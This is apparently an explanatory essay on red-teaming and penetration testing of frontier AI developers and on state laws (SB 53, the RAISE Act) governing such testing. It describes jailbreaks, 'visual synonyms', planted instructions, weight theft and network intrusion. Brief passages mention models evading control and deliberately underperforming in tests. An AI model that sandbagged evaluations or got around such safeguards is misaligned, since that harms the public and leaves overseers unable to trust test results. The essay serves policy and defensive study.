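# Mandatory red-teaming and penetration testing of AI models and their developers

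## What red-teaming and penetration testing of an AI developer involve

Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail using the methods a real adversary would use. The term comes from military war games, and computer security adopted it decades before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. A penetration test is a narrower exercise in which testers try, with permission and within an agreed scope, to break into computer systems, and then report what they found. Both kinds of test apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At first these companies decided for themselves whether to run such tests, but legislators have begun to make them mandatory, and the debate is now about what exactly the law should require.

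An attacker can target a frontier developer's model or the company itself. The model's safeguards (refusal training, filters and account checks) are meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. An attacker who gets past them can use the model to help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but only through the developer's own service, where staff may notice the account and close it. An attack on the company targets its networks, staff, buildings and research systems. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), an intruder there could steal training data, training methods, model designs and model weights, and could also disrupt the systems that train and serve models.

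The most important thing to protect is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A thief who copies them can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't filter its use or close the thief's account. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when developers choose to publish their weights, the safeguards that normally surround a deployed model are largely absent, and anyone can attack the weights with little restriction. Theft removes the same safeguards from a closed model. A developer with excellent safeguards but weak network security therefore protects the public only from misuse by its customers.

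### Red-teaming a model

The organisers of a red-teaming campaign first choose which harms to test for and what kind of attacker to assume. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs such campaigns with outside experts. Ideally, each area of testing has a guiding question that specifies the risk, who would be harmed, and who or what would pose it. OpenAI's priorities for the language model GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading images and bias.

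The assumed attacker matters as much as the harm. Safeguards that stop a novice with a free weekend may not stop a trained virologist with funding, so the two need different tests. Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams often don't state which attacker they assume. For example, research on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) often ignores whether the attacker could have found the same material through a web search.

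Next, the developer and testers agree on which version of the model to test, through what interface, and with what instructions. Testing an early snapshot without safeguards gives a first view of the model's underlying abilities. Testing the finished product, with monitoring and account enforcement running, shows what a customer could get out of it. Ahmad and colleagues point out that results from an early snapshot may be obsolete once the developer has trained the model further, while results from the released product arrive after users already have it.

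Testers next try to bring out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation, so that the test does not understate it. A model may fail because it cannot do the task or because the tester asked badly, and the two failures look alike from outside. Testers therefore rephrase their requests, allow many attempts, and give the model tools such as a browser or the means to run code. An early snapshot of the model lacks safeguards, but it also lacks the later training that makes a model useful, so it may look less able than the product will be.

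Testers attack models both by hand and with automated tools. People are good at finding flaws that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's testers, for example, got sexually explicit pictures out of DALL-E by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like the forbidden one. Automated tools can try many more attacks, with a model writing thousands of variants and another program grading the answers. Testers often combine the two methods by writing the first examples themselves and generating variants automatically. *AI security testing*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends sending attacks through the system as users reach it, so that the test includes the system's filters. It also recommends testing long conversations separately from single requests, because a constraint that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. If a model reads documents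 or web pages, attackers can also put hostile instructions in those.

For each success, the testers record the prompt, the output, the type of harm, its severity and their reasons for the rating. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so OWASP recommends reporting how often an attack works rather than a single pass or fail. If a jailbreak succeeds in 2 out of 100 attempts, one trial will very probably end in a refusal, but an attacker who makes fifty independent attempts has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of succeeding at least once. An attack success rate means little without the number of tries allowed and a definition of what counted as harmful. Testers also need to judge severity separately, considering how bad the output is, how easily the attacker could have got it elsewhere, and whether an alert would have reached the developer in time to act. OWASP also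 treats whatever the testers left untested as a finding to be reported.

Developers restrict who sees the test report because criminals could use any working jailbreak in it. They can fix a weakness with more training, a new filter or a stricter account rule. OpenAI strengthened its defences against visual synonyms before it released DALL-E. After testers found that GPT-4o, a model that speaks, sometimes imitated the user's voice, the company built a mitigation and an automatic check for unapproved voices. Such checks make retesting easy, but they cover only known failures. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends periodic new attacks to find out whether an update has opened new weaknesses or undone old repairs.

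### What a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

Such a campaign can test whether a system is capable of causing harm and whether its safeguards prevent that harm, two questions that are often confused. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) separates them by the type of argument a developer wants to make in its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An inability argument holds that the system could not do some harmful thing even without safeguards, while a control argument holds that its safeguards prevent it from doing so. Evidence for inability comes from capability tests, in which testers remove or bypass the safeguards and try to elicit the harmful capability, and evidence for control comes from safeguard tests, in which they leave all the safeguards on and try to evade them.

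A tester who confuses a model's capabilities with its safeguards can err in two ways. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the tester may record that it doesn't know how, and the next jailbreak will show that it does. In the opposite case, a jailbreak draws out a confident-sounding recipe that would never work. The safeguard has failed, but there is little danger until a later model gets the chemistry right and has the same gap in its filters.

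*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* names three main methods of testing models for weapons and hacking risks. Automated assessments are broad and repeatable but capture the back and forth of real misuse poorly. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary. Human uplift trials compare people who have access to a model with similar people who do not. In a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, some novices worked on biosecurity tasks with access to several frontier models, while others had only internet search. Uplift trials come closest to measuring how much difference the model makes, which is what a policymaker wants to know.

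Capability findings also go out of date. The same paper reports a view emerging from Anthropic's red-teaming of its model Opus 4.6, that the model multiplies a researcher's efforts but cannot produce truly novel insights. This judgement covers one model at one time, and it doesn't show what a successor can do or whether the filters around Opus 4.6 would withstand attack.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats evaluating safeguards as a separate task alongside measuring capabilities, and its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan, with a template for developers to fill in. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through one such evaluation for an imaginary AI assistant. The developer gives a red team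 a set of harmful requests and has them try to get each one fulfilled. The red team must have at least the means of a novice attacker, since a weaker team would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The evaluation produces a curve for each tester, relating the number of requests fulfilled to the time spent on evasion. This seems the right way to report the result, because a skilled team with enough time will usually get something through. The useful measure is how long that takes, compared with the patience and skill of the people the developer is worried about.

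### Penetration testing the company

The methods for testing the company's own systems are much older and more settled. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a penetration test as an imitation of real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. Most such tests look for combinations of flaws, because several small flaws exploited in sequence can give an intruder far more access than any one of them alone. The guide divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. For example, a frontier developer might put a worthless dummy file where it would keep real weights and ask a team to try to steal it.

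During planning, before any testing, the two sides write rules of engagement, which management signs. The rules set out the systems in scope, the permitted techniques, the hours, the points at which testers must stop, and a contact who can vouch for a tester if a security guard catches them. A test can lose its value if its scope leaves out important systems. NIST warns that a penetration test may damage or disable systems, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. A developer in the middle of an expensive training run therefore has good reason to keep testers away from the computers doing the training, even though these are among the systems that a thief or saboteur would most like to reach. As a compromise, testers can try to reach a dummy file on a comparable system.

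The rules also specify what access the testers start with. They receive little more than a range of network addresses in an outsider scenario, and an ordinary employee's account, or sometimes an administrator's, in an insider scenario. If the developer wants both, the testers usually run the outsider scenario first so that they do not use knowledge an outsider would lack.

In the discovery phase, the team collects staff names from public pages, maps the machines that can be reached from outside the network, and checks their software against databases of known flaws. Some teams also walk round the premises or go through the rubbish, where they may find passwords on paper. The team then gets in through a technical flaw or through a person, such as an employee who opens the wrong message or a help desk worker who resets a password for a plausible caller. This first foothold seldom gives the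 testers what they need, so they look around again, gain higher privileges, move to the next machine and repeat the process until they have the dummy file, run out of time, or find that the defenders have shut them out.

*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026), published in August, describes two exercises that show how much depends on the defenders. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defence, attacked a government body and a water organisation at their own request. It got into both with phishing emails. At the government body, the CISA team gained control of the domain and reached sensitive business systems unnoticed. The team also read the security staff's email and saw alerts about its own activity go unanswered among thousands of false alarms. At the water organisation, three employees clicked on the malicious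 link, and the security staff isolated their machines within 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

The defenders' quick response would normally have ended the test and left the inner systems unexamined, so CISA's team switched to an "assume breach" model. A few people inside the water organisation who knew of the exercise gave the testers the access they would have had if nobody had noticed them. The team then reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources before the defenders caught them again at the edge of the network that runs the physical equipment. The organisation that stopped the first attack therefore also had internal weaknesses, and both organisations had underestimated the risks in their cloud systems. An AI developer with a dummy weights file could use the same method to see how far a thief could get after an employee clicked one malicious link.

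At the end of a test, the testers describe each weakness, rate its risk and recommend a fix. NIST's *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), a bulletin that summarises the longer manual, also recommends looking for root causes, since a missing software update may result from a bad process for installing updates. Someone then has to make the repairs, and testers have to try the original attack again.

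### Penetration test, red-team exercise, bug bounty and audit

The terms "red-teaming" and "penetration testing" overlap in everyday use, and a law that confuses them may require the wrong test. A penetration test, in the strict sense, checks whether someone could break in and through which flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls it "a method for gaining assurance in the security of an IT system" in *CHECK penetration testing*. The company's technical staff can know about the test in advance, and a test they know about is cheaper and safer than a secret one.

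A red-team exercise tests whether an organisation's defenders would notice an attack and stop it. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes the agency's own exercises in those terms, and CISA also uses them to estimate how long an intruder could stay in a network. The exercise must be kept secret from the staff watching for attacks, though top management knows about it and consents. A covert team that has found one way in has no reason to look for others, so its report will not list them.

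In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. The bounty shows what a large, changing group can find when pay depends on results, and it reaches people the company would not have thought to hire. But no participant has agreed to examine any particular part of the system, so a month with few or no reports is weak evidence of security.

An audit checks a company's practices and claims against a standard, mostly through documents, settings, logs and interviews. NIST compares this with hands-on testing and finds that testing can give a more accurate picture of an organisation's security but is less likely to reveal weaknesses of policy and configuration. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a rule limiting who may access the weights, but only an attack will show whether a tricked employee's account can reach them anyway. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing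 (Pen testing)*, a glossary entry for software testers, likens a penetration test to a financial audit. Both are outside checks on whether an organisation's own daily work is effective, and a penetration test is a poor substitute for the daily search for flaws. On this view, a report full of well-known flaws mainly suggests that the company's routine search is not working.

### From war games to legal duties

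*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems, and in the 1990s "tiger teams" of hired experts did similar work for other organisations.

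OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. Within a year of ChatGPT's release that November, the hacker conference DEF CON held the largest public red-teaming exercise on AI models up to that time. A US executive order of 2023, quoted by Ahmad and colleagues, defined AI red-teaming as organised testing for weaknesses, most often by dedicated teams using an attacker's methods, and told NIST to write guidelines. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. A US law of 2002 already required federal agencies to test the security of their computer systems at least once a year.

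Researchers disagree about whether AI red-teaming is the same activity as cyber red-teaming. Sinha and colleagues argue that it is a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, drawing on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers had a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the preparation, scanning and vulnerability analysis that are standard in penetration testing. Real attackers use whichever part of a system is weakest, whether or not it uses AI. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI testers adopt explicit attacker profiles, rules of engagement and agreed procedures for disclosing flaws.

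Sinha and colleagues also describe how AI differs from ordinary software. Flaws in ordinary software tend to come from isolated mistakes that a programmer can often fix with a small code change, but many flaws in AI models have no known fix. Deliberately altered pictures have fooled image classifiers for over a decade, and defences have made little progress. The cause of a model's failure is often hard to identify, and the harm may fall on the public and not on the organisation under test. In some threat models the adversary is the software itself, acting against its developer's intentions. The nearest precedent in security is the disloyal employee. Those on the other side of the debate conclude that AI flaws need separate disclosure centres and bounty schemes, and that adopting cybersecurity's habits would impose the wrong structure on a young field.

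The case for joint teams looks strong for the theft of weights, or for a model that operates other software. It is weaker for the question of whether a model could teach a novice to make a pathogen, where skill at breaking into networks is of little use. Sinha and colleagues would bring in chemists and virologists for that. Majumdar and colleagues want to widen the term "red-teaming" much further. They see it as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds the system, with the question of whether AI is needed at all, and they consider the current hunt for flaws in finished models a narrower version of it. That may be good advice for a company, but it would be hard to enforce as a legal duty, since an inspector can check whether an attack took place far more easily than whether a firm has questioned its assumptions.

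### What "mandatory" can mean

A law can make testing mandatory in at least five ways, and it can apply different ones to the model and the company. The least demanding is a duty to test, which requires the developer to run a test and keep a record but lets it choose the testers, the scope and the assumed attacker. The developer can therefore comply by running an easy test.

Requiring developers to have outsiders do the testing takes some of those choices away. It also requires enough competent testers and a way to recognise them. Britain recognises penetration testers through its CHECK scheme, under which the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test public bodies and critical infrastructure.

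A duty to publish lets outsiders judge the testing. OpenAI already voluntarily describes its red-teaming in the documents that accompany its major models. Details of an unfixed flaw help attackers, however, so the rule has to define what a company may withhold and for how long.

A duty to repair requires a developer to act on what testing finds. This is straightforward for ordinary software. For model flaws with no known fix, the duty can only mean reducing the risk to an agreed level, for instance by adding layers of defence that make an attack slower and more expensive. Without such a duty, a developer could test thoroughly, hire outside testers, publish a serious weakness and still release the model without breaking any rule.

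The most demanding requirement is a duty to pass, under which a bad result stops a release or an activity. Somebody other than the developer has to set the pass mark. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, accept part of this when they say that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds". Thresholds are hard to choose for both models and companies. A model's attack success rate has no natural line between safe and unsafe. CISA's team got into both of the organisations it attacked, including the one with alert defenders, so a rule that failed every company whose outer defences were breached might fail nearly all of them. It would be more workable to fail a company only if the testers reached the dummy weights before anyone stopped them.

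## The case for letting developers run the tests and publish the results

Lawmakers in California and New York have so far chosen a light form of mandatory testing. A large developer decides for itself how to test its models and protect its weights, publishes its policy, and faces a fine if it violates that policy. Supporters argue that nobody outside the companies yet knows enough to write a good test into law.

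*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives the fullest recent statement of the argument. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while a late one may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Its solution is a law that produces evidence. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their practices work, and legislators use the results to write better rules. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened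 after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

The argument that tests written into law would soon be outdated is strong for red-teaming models. Testers still disagree about which attackers to imitate and how to report results, and if a 2023 statute had required tests against the jailbreaks known then, passing them would now show very little. The argument is much weaker for penetration tests of a company's networks, because the methods for those tests have long been settled.

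Singer and colleagues write that California's law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that the state will need better ways to evaluate models. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers of their report, which sets out how to verify AI companies, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has joined OpenAI. Their moves don't make the argument wrong, but readers may want to take them into account.

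### What California's SB 53 requires

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model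 commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control.

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, several of which concern testing. The company must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. It must also describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders or its own staff.

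None of these clauses requires a test or mentions red-teaming or penetration testing. The legislature's analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), confirms that the bill sets no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. A company could apparently satisfy the clause on third parties by writing that it hires outside testers when it sees a need. It could satisfy the clause on weights by describing its encryption and access controls, without asking anyone to attack them.

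Commitments in a developer's published framework are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR (Kodama and Chen, 2026). If a developer promises that an outside firm will try to steal a dummy weights file every year, it must hire that firm every year, but a rival that makes no such promise does not have to. The act therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A company can also weaken an existing promise if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

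SB 53's disclosure rules are firmer. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it may lawfully report that none did. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these matters, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

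A summary can leave out most of what a reader needs to judge a test. A company could report that its safeguards withstood expert red-teaming without giving the number of attempts, the time allowed or the skill of the attackers.

California also came close to requiring audits. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added a third-party audit requirement to SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill was based on companies "defining their own safety protocols", publishing them and then having to follow them. The audits would have started in 2030, which left time for a profession of AI auditors to grow. By early September the legislature had removed the requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish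 Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

### New York's RAISE Act and its missing audit

New York's law was cut back in a similar way, in two stages. When Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in March 2025, it required every large developer to hire a third party each year for an independent audit. The auditor would have read unredacted documents, assessed the company's compliance and internal controls, and signed a report for publication. The clause did not require the auditor to attack a model or a network.

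Legislators removed the audit duty before both chambers passed the bill in June 2025. *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), by MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reports that the duty had raised concerns about its cost to developers and its effectiveness. It also notes that California's working group published its final report the same week, calling "transparency and independent risk assessment" essential and recommending third-party audits. That report, which gave the "trust but verify" approach its name, recommended more outside checking than either state's law now requires.

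As passed, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. They also had to show state officials the safety protocol on request, with only the redactions federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a rewrite that removed both requirements. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies had been urging her to bring the text closer to SB 53. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

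| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Test records that let others repeat the tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| State officials may read the safety document without the company's redactions | Yes | Yes, except where federal law requires redaction | No such right |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 5% of the cost of training compute | $10 million | $1 million |

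In Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, blamed "AI oligarchs" for the rewrite. Julie Samuels of the trade group Tech:NYC defended the alignment with California. A company that works in both states saves effort when it can write one framework for both, but it would also have saved effort if California had copied New York.

The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists the same ten subjects as SB 53, including third-party assessment and the security of unreleased weights, and also requires a company to follow its own framework. The main difference in wording is that the company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. Kodama and Chen read this as requiring fuller frameworks than California does, so a developer that writes only that it "may consult outside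 experts" would find it harder to show compliance in New York than in California.

New York's act also creates a rule-making office within the Department of Financial Services. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could perhaps make companies disclose the number of attack attempts or the identity of their testers without a new statute. It probably could not order a test, because the act describes these extra powers in terms of information.

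### What the companies' frameworks promise

Both laws enforce whatever a company has written in its framework, so their strength depends on the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the organisation SaferAI, scores the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The paper scores each company on every criterion and gives quotations from the framework and reasons for each score.

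Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not promising what a competitor already promises.

The result on red-teaming is worse than the median suggests. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to open-ended red-teaming, in which testers search for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, so a breach would be hard to prove in court. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation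 of a framework under SB 53.

These scores cover only what companies' documents say, and a company may test more or less than it promises. The team scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement throughout. The criteria are also demanding, and the team accepts that low scores may be natural in so young a field. The near-zero result on open-ended red-teaming still matters under these laws, because a state can't fine a company for skipping tests it never promised to run.

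The scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Companies revise their frameworks, and SB 53 requires large developers to review theirs at least once a year, so individual scores go out of date. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in revisions without a clear justification. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a reason for each material change, which should at least make such weakening easier to see.

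### The objections to requiring more

Opponents of stricter mandates most often cite cost. The Cato Institute (2025) argues that money spent on compliance is unavailable for other projects, and that over time overly prescriptive regulation prevents some products from appearing. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* is a letter opposing the RAISE Act whose signatories include NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Business Software Alliance.

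This argument is most persuasive for small firms, which both states largely exempt. The RAISE bill that passed in June 2025 covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training frontier models, and a yearly test would probably add little to that spending. But the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet jointly complained that SB 53 left out small companies able to build risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. A testing mandate that covered such companies would bring the cost problem back.

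Delay is another drawback. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, according to Kodama and Chen. Those four weeks matter to a company racing its competitors, although the company can use the time for other preparations.

Others fear that a law would lock in weak methods. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules. Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 likewise praised disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the bill that Newsom had vetoed. A legislature can avoid much of this danger by requiring a test in the statute and letting a regulator set and update the method. But building a regulator with expert staff takes money and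 time. A disclosure law also creates a kind of lock-in, because it gives legal backing to whatever companies are already doing.

A requirement to hire outsiders also depends on there being competent outsiders to hire. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) attacked Illinois's bill for yearly independent audits, since signed into law, on the ground that such auditors had no licensing requirements, certification criteria or broadly recognised standards. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, the California Chamber of Commerce called a proposed state register of AI auditors "premature" for much the same reason, and its witness warned of "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". Testing firms could also become captive to the developers they test. The law would create the market for their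 services, but a handful of developers would provide most of their income, and a firm that gave its clients failing results too often might lose them.

At the same hearing, the chief executive of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the register, replied that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". The comparison is imperfect, because accountants have agreed rules for what correct accounts look like and red-teamers have nothing so definite. Still, few firms will train AI auditors if nobody has to hire them, so the profession may take a long time to mature unless the state first creates demand for it.

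California has since begun to establish AI auditing as a profession. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits from then on. The Business Software Alliance opposed both, arguing that California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

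Not all developers oppose mandates. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. In June it had published a blueprint for federal law, summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, including the Illinois audit duty, and then stop states from making their own. A single federal mandate may well be cheaper for a company than complying with several state regimes.

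R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* raises a common objection to disclosure, warning that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. Developers can avoid this by redacting their reports, but every redaction leaves outsiders with less to verify.

### Companies marking their own work

The most serious complaint about developer-run testing is that the company designs the test and writes the summary while having a large financial stake in the release. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may be more useful for a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

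Supporters can answer that SB 53 changes developers' incentives even if they assess themselves. A developer that misdescribes its results risks a fine, and the act protects employees responsible for risk who report violations. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies, and SaferAI could not have scored twelve frameworks if the companies had kept them private. Anthropic argued in its letter that without a law, competition could push laboratories to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly observes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do. Writing existing practice into law is worthwhile if that practice would otherwise decline.

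These answers are reasonable, but they mostly concern honesty, and a company can report honestly on a weak test. To catch that, someone has to examine more than the summary, and the two acts give the state few ways to do so. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports. The provisions on frameworks and reporting in both acts give officials no routine right to read the unredacted results, question the testers or run their own tests. The attorney general can sue a company that violates its framework, but first has to learn of the violation, perhaps from an employee.

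So far the laws rely more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. That may be acceptable while researchers are still working out how to red-team a model, since a bad compulsory test could falsely reassure people. Relying on trust is harder to justify for the security of model weights. US federal agencies already have to test their own systems every year, and a state could require the same of a frontier developer without settling any open question about AI.

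## The case for requiring tests by independent outside bodies

The disclosure laws in California and New York give the public a developer's own account of its tests but few ways to check it. Supporters of outside verification want people who don't work for the developer to examine its confidential information and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. The fullest statement of this view is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a paper with several dozen contributors from universities, research institutes and testing organisations. It defines a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information".

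### What outsiders would add

The argument for outside testing starts with the limits of what developers publish. Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, such as how they think an attacker would use a model to build a biological weapon, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Readers of a published summary also usually can't tell whether the result would hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or left out bad results. Brundage and colleagues expect these problems to get worse, because some of the most dangerous systems may only ever run inside the company and more capable models may deliberately perform badly in tests.

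They also argue that self-assessment fails even when a company is honest. A close-knit team may talk itself out of its doubts, and managers with a launch date may press safety staff to narrow a test or sign it off early. Outsiders are less exposed to both pressures. The paper cites pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found safety problems that developers then fixed. These tests show that outsiders can find things insiders miss, but they are weaker evidence about private firms that a developer has to hire, because both testers are government bodies that developers chose to let in.

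An auditor who works with several developers can also compare them and pass on good practice. Without audits, a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less, and customers can't tell them apart. If only some companies agree to audits, the careful ones bear the expense while the public is still exposed to risks from the others. This is probably the best reason to make audits compulsory. Yet the paper's list of next steps includes government purchasing rules, clearer insurance cover, accreditation for auditors and legal protection for good-faith testers, but no general legal duty to undergo an audit.

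Much of the argument relies on comparisons with other industries. Independent bodies check company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains, and companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, product laboratories and penetration testers under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues note that in many industries such oversight began only after a disaster. Capitol News Illinois reported that Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored Illinois's audit law in the state House, made a similar comparison with cars, electricity and air travel when the governor signed the law.

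Financial auditing is an imperfect precedent, because having an outside auditor did not prevent Enron's collapse. Congress afterwards created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The paper proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to revoke accreditation. It also acknowledges that audits are of little use without meaningful standards to audit against. Some of its contributors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test models or products and could gain work from the proposal.

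### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from a week reviewing some documents to months inside a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much of an auditor's conclusion depends on claims by the company that the auditor did not verify.

AAL-1 matches the best outside assessments today. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier, requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risk across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 auditors assume even less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception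 by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, and the paper calls for research and trial audits to develop them.

Suppose a developer claims that nobody can copy its weights without approval from two senior staff. At the lowest level of audit, an auditor might read the policy and a sample of logs that the company supplied. In a more demanding audit, the auditor would examine the access system itself and interview the people who run it. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need confidence that the company had no undisclosed second copy of the weights, which is much harder to establish.

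The proposal covers the company as well as the model. Its four categories of risk are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction. An auditor who tested only the released model could miss a danger in a system the company uses internally, or in the way managers decide what is safe enough. Auditors would therefore see training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. A few of them would see the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

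The paper recommends private auditors, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Lawmakers have so far adopted parts of this programme, only some of which require adversarial testing.

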